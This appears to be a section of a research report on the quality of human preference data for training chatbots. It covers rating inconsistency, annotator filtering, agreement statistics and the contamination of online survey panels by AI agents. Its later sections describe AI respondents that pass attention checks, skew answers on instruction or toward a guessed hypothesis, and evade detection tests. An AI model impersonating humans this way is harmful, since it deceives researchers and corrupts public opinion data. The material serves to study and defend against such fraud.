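Even with perfect national samples, researchers would have to choose how to combine them. Suppose 60% of Indians and 40% of French people prefer answer A. The combined figure is about 59% if every person counts equally, because India has roughly 20 times as many people as France, and 50% if every country counts equally. Statisticians can calculate both figures, but their methods don't determine which one a chatbot should follow, or whether it should give different answers in the two countries.

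Translation makes the comparison even harder, since a polite refusal in English may sound rude or evasive in Hindi. Bilingual people could judge both versions, but they are not typical of either population. A sensible first step would be to build good samples in a few countries with reliable address lists or population registers, publish each country's results separately, and name those countries wherever the data appear instead of calling the results global.

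## Studies of rating consistency and quality control

Even a perfect sample of the public can only supply preferences that people actually have. Someone who sees two chatbot answers has to pick one even if they don't care about the difference, and the dataset records that choice in the same way as a strong preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers have worked hard on combining people's ratings but have hardly checked whether those ratings reflect any preference. They suggest that many ratings are non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no opinion on the question. People answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost random answers.

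Other ratings are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. They may even choose A over B, then score B higher when rating each separately. Ghafouri and colleagues accept, however, that someone who picks A in three settings out of four still has a weak preference for A, and that developers can reasonably train on it.

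People can also have firm preferences but understand the question differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. If older annotators mostly read it as practical and younger ones as comforting, a public source could mistake their different readings of the word for a conflict of values between generations. Asking the same people again would not expose the mistake, because each would read the word the same way and give the same answer.

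### The reanalysis of PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. In PRISM, the Oxford-led collection of ratings from 1,500 people, they found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which was true of 136 pairs. In about half of those, the chatbot had given different answers, so different scores could be reasonable. In 44 of them, the prompt, answer and model were all identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average.

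One participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly involving greetings and simple facts. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

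The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases are evidence that such swings happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. The classification is also open to interpretation. PRISM's participants often saw several answers at once and could not see the number they were giving, so someone might have scored the same greeting lower because it appeared beside a better one.

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), records how harmful people think requests to a chatbot are. In it, 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 prompts, mostly chosen to be borderline, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to one prompt about how to override a nuclear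 reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. One reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering.

### What filtering would change

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reverses the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The results in their appendix show smaller effects. They split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then simulated majority votes by drawing five people at a time. Using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the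 two, although nobody would apply both filters. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Dropping half the annotators at random would also reverse some verdicts, especially on borderline prompts.

The measure of inconsistency raises a more serious doubt. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person

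$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance of equally many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But prompts on the same theme ranged from mild to dangerous. Suppose one person rates every question about self-harm between 90 and 100 because the subject alarms them, while another gives 10 to questions about prevention and 95 to requests for methods. The second person will usually get the higher ratio, despite possibly having read the prompts more carefully.

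The "inconsistent" annotators may have rated prompts as less harmful because they drew distinctions between prompts on the same subject. Someone who does this has a lower average rating and more variation within the subject than someone who condemns all of it. A source that removed these annotators would lose their point of view and present the stricter one as more reliable. Demographic checks would probably not reveal the loss, because age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested barely predicted a person's ratio.

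*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found that established filters carry a similar risk. The study tested three filters on two datasets with known spammers. In the first, 123 people had rated potentially harmful language, and the dataset's creators had identified 19 of them as spammers. In the second, 207 crowdworkers had answered questions about their work, and 40 were spammers. Each filter scored people by their answers alone and removed those with the lowest scores.

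The filters often removed people who disagreed with the rest and left the spammers in. Even though 15 to 19% of the annotators were spammers, removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which made their answers less random than those of genuine annotators. A filter that looks for unusual answers will therefore miss someone who always clicks the most popular option.

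Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable, partly because other researchers had not kept the spammers' answers. A public source should flag suspect answers and keep them, so that outsiders can try a different filter.

### How often people change their answers

Asking people the same question again gives more direct evidence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check changed their answers to these comparisons about 6 to 20% of the time. They did so more often when each patient had some advantages over the other.

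Judgments of chatbot answers may be less stable. In a test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and picked the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance.

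A figure of 68% could mean two very different things, even if ties are ignored. Everyone might have a weak preference and choose their usual favourite 80% of the time:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Or 36% of the judgments might be completely firm and the other 64% random:

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

Repeating a comparison once can't show whether everyone has a weak preference, in which case every vote is informative, or whether 64% of votes are random, in which case most of the dataset is noise. Ten rounds could, because about 11% of judgments would stay the same throughout if all preferences were weak, compared with 36% if some were firm and the rest random. Keswani and colleagues' design comes close to this, with six to ten answers per person to each repeated comparison.

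People also sometimes have good reasons to change their answers. Over time, some participants in the kidney study based their choices on fewer patient characteristics. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired and taken a shortcut. Nobody can tell which from votes alone, so a data source should ask a sample of the people who change their answers why they did.

### Instructions and question testing

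Better questions can prevent some of these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing a broad word such as "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, each with examples. For important datasets, they also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the question and reached their answers.

A source can test how it words a question by showing different versions to two random halves of its sample. With 500 people in each half, a gap of more than about six percentage points in the share choosing response A is unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions have to ask for the same judgment. "Is this response accurate and complete?" is not a rewording of "Is this response accurate?" because it adds a requirement.

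Survey researchers also use differential item functioning analysis to find questions that groups understand differently. They match people from two groups who give similar answers overall, then look for a question on which the matched people still disagree. If older and younger annotators agreed about accuracy, clarity and tone but not about helpfulness, they would probably be interpreting the word "helpful" differently. But they might instead disagree about the responses themselves, so researchers would have to interview them to find out.

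Training annotators has drawbacks as well as benefits. It can bring people's answers closer together, as *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) suggests. Two annotators scored how subjective some texts were, and at first their scores had almost nothing in common. When they scored the texts again, their scores had a correlation of 0.68, higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second scores. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because the texts included some on which the two had strongly disagreed. But they may also have come to understand the task in the same way.

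Researchers want annotators to learn from example answers when the task has a definition to learn. On a value question, such as whether a chatbot should discuss abortion, examples of "good" answers would teach annotators the institution's opinion. Training for value questions should therefore cover how to use the software and what the question means, with practice examples on uncontroversial subjects.

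### Gold items and repeated items

Gold items work well when the answers are beyond dispute. Suppose each annotator gets ten two-option gold items and must answer at least eight correctly. Someone clicking at random passes about 5% of the time, while a careful person who gets 95% of such questions right passes about 99% of the time.

If the ten items are about contested values and the institution has chosen the answers it considers reasonable, someone who honestly disagrees on three of them always fails, however carefully they read. The remaining annotators will agree with the institution more than the public does, and the data will not show that anyone was excluded.

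Repeated items avoid this problem because they don't require a correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At a rate of 5%, 20 repeats would require each person to judge 400 items, while PRISM's participants rated about 46 answers each.

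Even 20 repeated questions measure one person's consistency only roughly. Someone who would give the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from about 62% to 98%. A public source with many short-term annotators should therefore use repeats mainly to test its questions. If 1,000 people each answer two items again, the source gets 2,000 repeats, which is enough to show which types of question produce unstable answers, and it doesn't have to exclude anyone.

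### Agreement statistics

If two people label responses independently and usually agree, that suggests they are responding to something real. But some agreement happens by chance, and several statistics correct for it. An example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, has Meg and Owen each labelling the same ten items 0 or 1. Here, 1 could mean that a chatbot's response contains a factual error and 0 that it doesn't. Counting the items by the two labels they received gives:

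| | Owen says 1 | Owen says 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Meg says 1 | 1 item | 1 item |
| Meg says 0 | 3 items | 5 items |

They agree on six items out of ten, which sounds better than it is. Krippendorff's alpha compares how often they disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

The observed disagreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. Meg and Owen gave 14 zeros and 6 ones between them, so two of those labels drawn at random differ with probability

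$$\frac{2 \times 14 \times 6}{20 \times 19} = 0.442$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, calculates chance agreement from how often each person uses each label, and is 0.091 here. Meg and Owen agree mainly because both choose 0 most of the time.

Agreement between annotators can mislead even on factual questions. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that two people who make the same mistake agree perfectly, and that accurate people can get a low kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, when nearly all the items have the same answer. Suppose 95% of responses are correct, and two annotators are each 90% accurate on both correct and incorrect responses. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of responses.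 They would agree on 76% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.25.

On value questions, a low alpha may simply reflect a divided public. Suppose 62% of people prefer the more direct answer on half the prompts and 38% prefer it on the other half. A representative sample of careful raters who never changed their minds would have an alpha of about 0.06. Removing the minority would raise alpha but misrepresent the public.

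### The Dawid-Skene model

Agreement statistics don't reveal who is right. The usual way to find out without knowing the correct answers comes from medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the truth. The method alternates between two steps, which the data-labelling company Toloka sets out in the documentation for its software:

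1. Estimate the probability of each possible label for every item, using people's answers, their current error rates and how common each label is.
2. Estimate each person's error rates again, using their answers and the new label probabilities.

The computer often starts by treating the majority's answer as correct, then repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

A numerical example from Passonneau and Carpenter shows how the first step can overrule a majority. Applied to factual errors, it would run as follows. One response in five contains an error. Ann flags 75% of the faulty responses but also 40% of the correct ones. Ben flags 65% and 30%, and Cara 90% and 20%. Ann and Ben flag a particular response, but Cara doesn't. The evidence that it is faulty is

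$$0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975$$

and the evidence that it is correct is

$$0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$$

The probability of an error is 0.00975 divided by the sum of the two, or about 11%. Cara's vote outweighs Ann's and Ben's together because she rarely misses an error, while they often raise false alarms. In the second step, this response counts as 0.89 of a correct response, so it raises Ann's and Ben's estimated false-alarm rates.

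Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdworkers' labels for the meanings of 45 words in sentences, with up to 25 people judging each sentence. It assigned high certainty to most labels, and the crowdworkers cost less than half as much as trained annotators. The model can also use labels from someone who reliably gives the wrong answer, by reversing them. But it fails when too many people answer falsely in the same way.

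The model is unsuitable for value questions because it assumes that every item has one true label. If 620 people think a chatbot should name the winner of the 2020 election and 380 think it should stay out of the subject, the procedure treats the 380 as mistaken. If they are also in the minority on similar questions, their estimated error rates rise and their votes count for less.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapted the method to estimate a separate true label for each group of people. They tested it on simulated data with five labels per item and 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. As the two groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and Dawid-Skene became worse at recovering the minority's opinions. The new method recovered most of them, though it still did better for the majority. If annotators were assigned at random, about a third of the items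 would have no minority annotator.

In these simulations, everyone in a group holds the same opinion, but real groups are much less uniform. When Li and colleagues tried to predict the PluriHarms ratings from annotators' demographic and psychological traits, the traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Even so, a public source that estimated one "true" answer for women and another for men would erase most of the disagreement within each group.

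### Ties and "don't know" answers

Forcing people to choose records a preference even when they have none. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were "about the same". Ties also change how much people appear to disagree. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares people's judgments of AI-generated research ideas, with ties allowed. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one person saw a difference and the other didn't.

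Raters need at least two options besides A and B, "both are equally good" and "I can't judge", because only the first expresses an opinion about the responses. How developers count ties affects training. If 30 people choose A, 20 choose B and 50 call it a tie, ignoring the ties gives A 60% of the vote and a Bradley-Terry score about 0.4 higher than B's. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduces A's share to 55% and the gap to about 0.2.

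Options such as "I can't judge" also let people in a hurry skip questions. If less confident people use "I can't judge" more often, leaving out those answers makes the remaining sample less representative. The source should publish how often each group uses the option. Ghafouri and colleagues advise against penalising people for using it, and suggest treating a high rate as a sign of a possible problem with the question.

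### Pay and fatigue

The kidney study paid participants $12 an hour and the study of chatbot memory paid $14, but neither varied the rate to test whether higher pay improves ratings. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts compared pay rates in 2009 on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The tasks were sorting images and solving word puzzles, so the result may not apply to judgments about values. Higher pay could still help a public source by persuading a wider range of people to take part.

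The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. Someone who earns a fixed sum per comparison makes more per hour by reading less. Hourly pay removes that incentive, though it needs a limit on how long people can take. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest reviewing unusually fast answers, but speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a quick answer may reflect a firm opinion. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer gave less stable answers, perhaps because the choices were harder for them.

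A source could measure fatigue by showing each person the prompts in a different random order. Sessions would be too long if answers to the same prompts were less stable at the end of a session than at the beginning, or if people increasingly chose whichever response appeared on the left. PluriHarms asked everyone to rate 150 prompts, and a source should test that workload before adopting it.

### Paying people for honest answers

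When nobody knows the right answer, an institution can't pay people for being correct. The simplest alternative is to pay a bonus when two people agree, but on value questions this rewards people with minority views for lying. If 62% of people choose A, someone who supports B has a 38% chance of a bonus for answering honestly and a 62% chance for answering A.

Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a better scheme in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted:

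$$\text{score} = \log\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

where the average is a geometric mean. If 60% choose A and the average prediction was 50%, people who chose A score 0.18. If 40% choose B and the average prediction for B was also 50%, people who chose B score −0.22.

Even a minority answer earns a positive score under this rule if people expected it to be rarer still. Honest answers have the best expected score because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Supporters of B expect B to be more popular than supporters of A expect it to be. They therefore think the public as a whole underestimates B, which makes B the answer they expect to score best. The argument requires many participants who share the same background beliefs and expect others to be honest too.

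Field evidence on rewarding truthful answers is mixed. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that more truthful answers, as judged by Prelec's scoring, would lead to a larger donation to charity. This group admitted to more of these practices. But being told that honesty would be rewarded may have mattered more than the formula, which few people could have checked. In 2014, Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested a related scheme that paid people according to how their reports compared with those of others. In a repeated game, participants learned to coordinate on uninformative answers that earned them money, while most of those who received a fixed payment told the truth.

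Neither experiment involved judgments of chatbot answers. On familiar political questions, people might learn which answers usually earn a bonus and stop giving their own. Payment also can't draw an honest preference from someone who doesn't have one. A public source would do better to start with fixed pay and test truth-telling bonuses on a random part of its sample.

### Checks for facts, quality and values

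For a factual question, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election, a feedback source can use almost all the standard controls. It can choose raters with relevant knowledge, train them to check sources, test them with gold items and combine their answers with Dawid-Skene. It should publish the estimated probability of each label and have an expert review uncertain labels. Agreement statistics are useful here if it also reports how common each label is.

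Judgments of quality, such as which of two accounts of an election is clearer, need less strict checks. Gold items should include only obvious cases, such as a good explanation paired with one whose sentences are out of order. Asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity would show whether people disagree about the answers or about what "better" means. The source should allow ties, repeat some items, and keep every vote, because some readers prefer short accounts and others prefer detailed ones.

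Whether a chatbot should name the winner or stay out of the subject is a question of values, so the source can't use people's answers to judge how carefully they rated. It should instead place attention checks with obvious answers elsewhere in the session. It should also show the two responses in random order, test more than one wording, and ask a random part of the sample again a few weeks later. If 60% favour naming the winner but a third of the people asked again change their answer, developers need to see both figures before they train a model on the votes.

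## Tests of AI-generated answers in online panels

Attention checks, repeated items and truth-telling bonuses all rely on a person giving the answers, which is no longer safe to assume online. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser, can fill in a survey by itself. People can also take the survey themselves but get their answers from a chatbot. Random clicks mostly shrink the measured gap between two responses, but a chatbot's choices lean in one direction.

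Suppose 40% of the public prefer response A, and a fifth of the annotators copy the verdict of a chatbot that always picks A. If the other annotators are typical of the public, A's share of the vote is

$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 52\%$$

and a public source would report a majority for A that doesn't exist. It would also have paid human rates for AI feedback.

### Westwood's AI respondent

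*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a system that answers surveys as an invented person would. Each run started with a new persona with an age, income, education level, home state and party. The system also kept track of its earlier answers, so an 88-year-old with grown children reported spending no time at children's sports events. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, mostly used OpenAI's o4-mini, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

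The main test used 20 attention checks with 300 personas each, for a total of 6,000 trials. The system made ten errors, a pass rate of 99.8%. (The paper's larger figure of 43,800 counts the answers from all its experiments.) It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. It also did well on "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. It declined to attempt them 97.7% of the time. But it correctly named about 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

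Adding a one-sentence instruction to favour the Republicans raised the share of answers choosing their 2028 presidential candidate from 38% to 97%, while the personas reported much the same party loyalties as before. The system could also slant results without any instruction. In a repeat of a well-known experiment on support for military strikes, it correctly guessed the researchers' hypothesis in over 84% of trials, and its answers supported that hypothesis more strongly than human participants' answers had. An agent judging chatbot answers might similarly favour whichever answer the institution seemed to want.

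Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers could have changed the apparent leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The numbers are this small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,599 people, the average size, a candidate ahead by ten people would lead by 0.6 points, and eleven fake answers for the rival would reverse the order. Westwood did not add fake answers to a real poll, and acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts on a panel and invitations to the survey.

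The 99.8% figure also shows only that the answers looked human, not that they would have fooled a platform that monitors keyboard activity. To save time, Westwood collected the answers directly from the language model and skipped the slower part of the system, which imitates a person's typing and mouse movements. He did demonstrate the complete system on a live survey page. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), which announced an award for the paper, overstates his tests by saying that he tried every detection method in use and that all failed.

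### The dispute over the threat

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood's paper and its successors conflate three risks. A person may ask a chatbot for help with some answers, a person may open a survey and hand it to an agent, or agents may operate accounts on a survey platform with nobody involved. The third is much harder because the platform checks identities and devices and compares each account's behaviour over many surveys. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey once it is open, but nobody has shown that agents can operate undetected on a well-run platform in numbers large enough to change results.

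That criticism is sound, and Westwood himself writes that he does not claim such agents dominate panels. Rothschild and colleagues' criticism that Westwood withheld his code is less fair. He writes in his manuscript that he released the code for generating and analysing the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into a survey site. Outsiders can therefore check the answers, but not how the agent imitates a person typing.

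The critics also disclose commercial interests. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, which PRISM used to recruit its participants, and David Rothschild is a former adviser to Prolific. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May 2026. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon adds that Westwood never compared the system's answers with those of real people, and that survey fraudsters make little money on a platform that limits each person to one account.

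Westwood has since accepted that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. But he argues that if one professor can build such a system, groups that trade in survey accounts can build better ones. He and Samuel Frederick audited one platform, checking typing speed and pasting for signs of AI use. Rothschild and colleagues object that the pair did not publish the audit's questionnaire or sampling method, and that they counted AI use that ordinary precautions would have prevented.

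### Measured rates in live panels

Prolific paid for the largest field study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and mainly used Prolific's own detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, five AI agents each completed a survey 25 times in a preliminary test. The detector flagged all 125 of these surveys and none of the 124 that people completed.

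The detector made no errors in 124 cases, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. The human participants had high approval ratings on Prolific, so ordinary participants might trigger more false alarms. Running five agents 25 times each also provides little evidence of how the detector would handle an agent built to evade it.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that, in its main study, the detector flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else. The flagged answers were poor and resembled those of scripted bots more than those of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents mattered several times more than the flagged respondents did.

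Two of the study's researchers work for Prolific and a third once advised it. The rest told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Westwood turned down an invitation to take part, citing Prolific's financial stake. He also pointed out that outside researchers cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent measurement, with published data and materials. The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to learn how often real humans fail. Some tests were unusable because more than 16% of these people failed them. Five worked well. One looked for unnatural typing or pasting, one looked for knowledge that few humans have, and two checked whether respondents followed instructions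 in transparent text that only a machine would normally read. The fifth was Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour seems. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of these five tests.

| Where the respondents came from | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
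| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate amounts to 12 people and does not differ significantly from the rate for people tested in person. Both studies therefore support the claim that few agents were active on Prolific. Their results for the other platforms differ, probably in part because they counted different things. Prolific's detector is meant to identify agents, while the tests that Zhang and colleagues used can also flag a person who looks up an answer or pastes in text. Zhang and colleagues' percentages are therefore better read as rates of suspicious behaviour than of AI agents.

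The same study tested whether more sophisticated agents could evade the tests. When the researchers gave commercial agents an expanded version of Westwood's instructions, the five tests caught every run in which the agent worked alone. They also caught all six agents designed to avoid detection by independent experts who had not seen the survey. Another expert, who knew the tests in advance and could practise on them, produced an agent that the tests never caught. This agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, compared with a payment of $1.

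At that price, nobody would cheat for the money, but someone who wanted to change the result might. The 201 false votes needed to reverse a 600 to 400 split would cost about $1,250 in computing. The attacker would also need 201 accounts, but could reuse them on all other prompts. The difficulty of getting accounts is a source's main protection against this kind of attack.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

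Most account checks miss annotators who get help from a chatbot, because these annotators have real identities and normal account histories. In a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did very often. The researchers promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's chances of future work, but some people may still have hidden it.

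*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were plainly a chatbot's, including one that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people also copy and paste for reasons unrelated to AI, so the 45% figure does not measure AI use. Rilla and colleagues also cite a study of crowdworkers in which up to 24% used a language model after the researchers asked them not to.

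These figures mostly concern written answers, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Choosing between two responses takes one click, so annotators have less reason to seek help, though they might if the responses are long or technical. A click also leaves much less evidence than a written answer, and the most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the analysis of typing, can't be used on it. Someone who photographs the screen, asks a chatbot on their phone and clicks its choice would pass nearly every test.

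A public source could ask for a short written reason with some votes, as Meta did for Community Alignment, and analyse how people typed it. Asking for a reason would also encourage some people to use a chatbot when they otherwise would not. A source should therefore not treat AI help with the wording of a reason as proof that AI chose the vote. Some annotators use chatbots to translate or to correct their grammar, and rejecting them would remove people who write less confidently.

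### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Cost to the source | Privacy loss | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by postal address | High, mostly for finding and persuading people | The source knows where annotators live | People without a fixed address and those who ignore the invitation |
| Identity checks | Moderate, mostly at enrolment | Names, documents and sometimes a photograph | People without documents or unwilling to share them |
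| Supervised sessions | High, and repeated for every session | Staff see or hear the annotator at work | People without a camera, a quiet room or free time when staff are available |
| Behavioural detection | Low per session, but needs constant updating | Records of typing, mouse movements and devices | People who use dictation or screen readers, or who type unusually |
| Proof-of-personhood credentials | Low if people already have them, high if not | Little to the source, possibly a lot to the issuer | People who can't or won't get one |

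Recruiting by post gives the best protection against fake accounts, because attackers cannot volunteer. If a source wrote to 10,000 of the roughly 130 million US households, someone controlling 1,000 addresses would have less than a one in ten chance of receiving even one invitation. On an opt-in panel, the same person could sign up 1,000 times if the platform failed to notice. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, describes randomly recruited panels as generally immune to bogus respondents. Pew runs such a panel, so it has a stake in that view, but Westwood reaches a similar conclusion. Recruiting by post cannot stop an invited person from asking a chatbot for answers.

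Identity checks can shrink a survey sample and still raise its share of bogus respondents. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 Americans on an opt-in panel and asked for their names and addresses so that it could look for them in a commercial database of registered voters. Only 49% agreed, and Pew found a match for 73% of those, so the check removed 64% of the sample. To measure how many bogus respondents remained, Pew counted people who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. They made up 7% of the full sample and 12% of the matched one.

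The check failed because the people who refused to give their details were more honest than those who agreed. Only 3% of those who refused gave so many yes answers. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched the voter list, possibly someone else's. A passport check would be harder to fool than a voter list and would not exclude people who aren't registered to vote. But it would still drive away people who value their privacy, and their opinions about AI may well differ from those of the people who stay.

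A single identity check at enrolment also doesn't show who uses the account later. Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, showed suspicious participants on Mechanical Turk pictures of objects that have different names in Indian and American English. The Association for Psychological Science reports that 96% used the Indian names. Litman's team also interviewed suspected bots by video and found that they were people. The team found Facebook posts offering accounts for sale as well. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* mentions US criminal charges over schemes that paid people to impersonate legitimate survey takers. A public data source could repeat the identity check at random times, but this would be more intrusive.

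Simple trap questions did better in the Pew study. Pew asked people whether they had visited the International Space Station, used an invented social network called Fizzypress, served on a rare type of icebreaker, or received money from a government agency that closed in 1920. Removing the 18% who said yes to any of these cut the share of people who agreed with nearly everything from 7% to 1%. The questions cost almost nothing and require no personal data. But Westwood's system passed every such question, so although they catch careless or greedy people, they would probably miss a capable AI agent.

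Behavioural tests for such agents cost little per session, but when agents are rare, even accurate tests wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 annotators are agents and the tests catch all ten. If the tests also flag 2.4% of the 990 real people, the same rate as when people were tested in person, about 24 people would be wrongly flagged. A source that excluded everyone flagged would lose more than two real people for every agent it caught. Some errors would also fall on particular groups, such as blind people, whose screen readers may read out hidden instructions meant for machines.

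Detecting AI-generated answers also conflicts with openness, because someone who knows the tests can design an agent to pass them. The only agent that Zhang and colleagues' tests never caught was the one whose designer knew the tests, so they advise changing the tests often and keeping them unpredictable. A public source could keep its current tests secret, publish them once it stops using them, and give outside auditors access in the meantime. It should also publish how many people it excluded, from which groups, and how the results would look if the excluded people's votes were counted.

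A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital token that an issuer gives to each person only once. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are a unique human without revealing who they are. This suits a data source that needs one account per person but doesn't need names. The issuer still has to check that each applicant hasn't already received a credential, using either official documents or biometrics, such as the iris scans used by the company behind the World project. Holders can also sell or lend a credential, or log in with it and let an AI agent take over. None of the field studies above tested these credentials, so it is unknown how many annotators would refuse to use them.

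Supervised sessions come closest to showing that a person made the judgment alone. Rilla and colleagues describe live video calls in which participants answer aloud and a researcher records what they say, and consider this the strongest verification available. If annotators earn £9 an hour, as in PRISM, giving each one a supervisor paid £20 an hour would more than triple the wage bill. One supervisor watching five annotators would add £4 per annotator-hour, but could easily miss a phone beside the keyboard.

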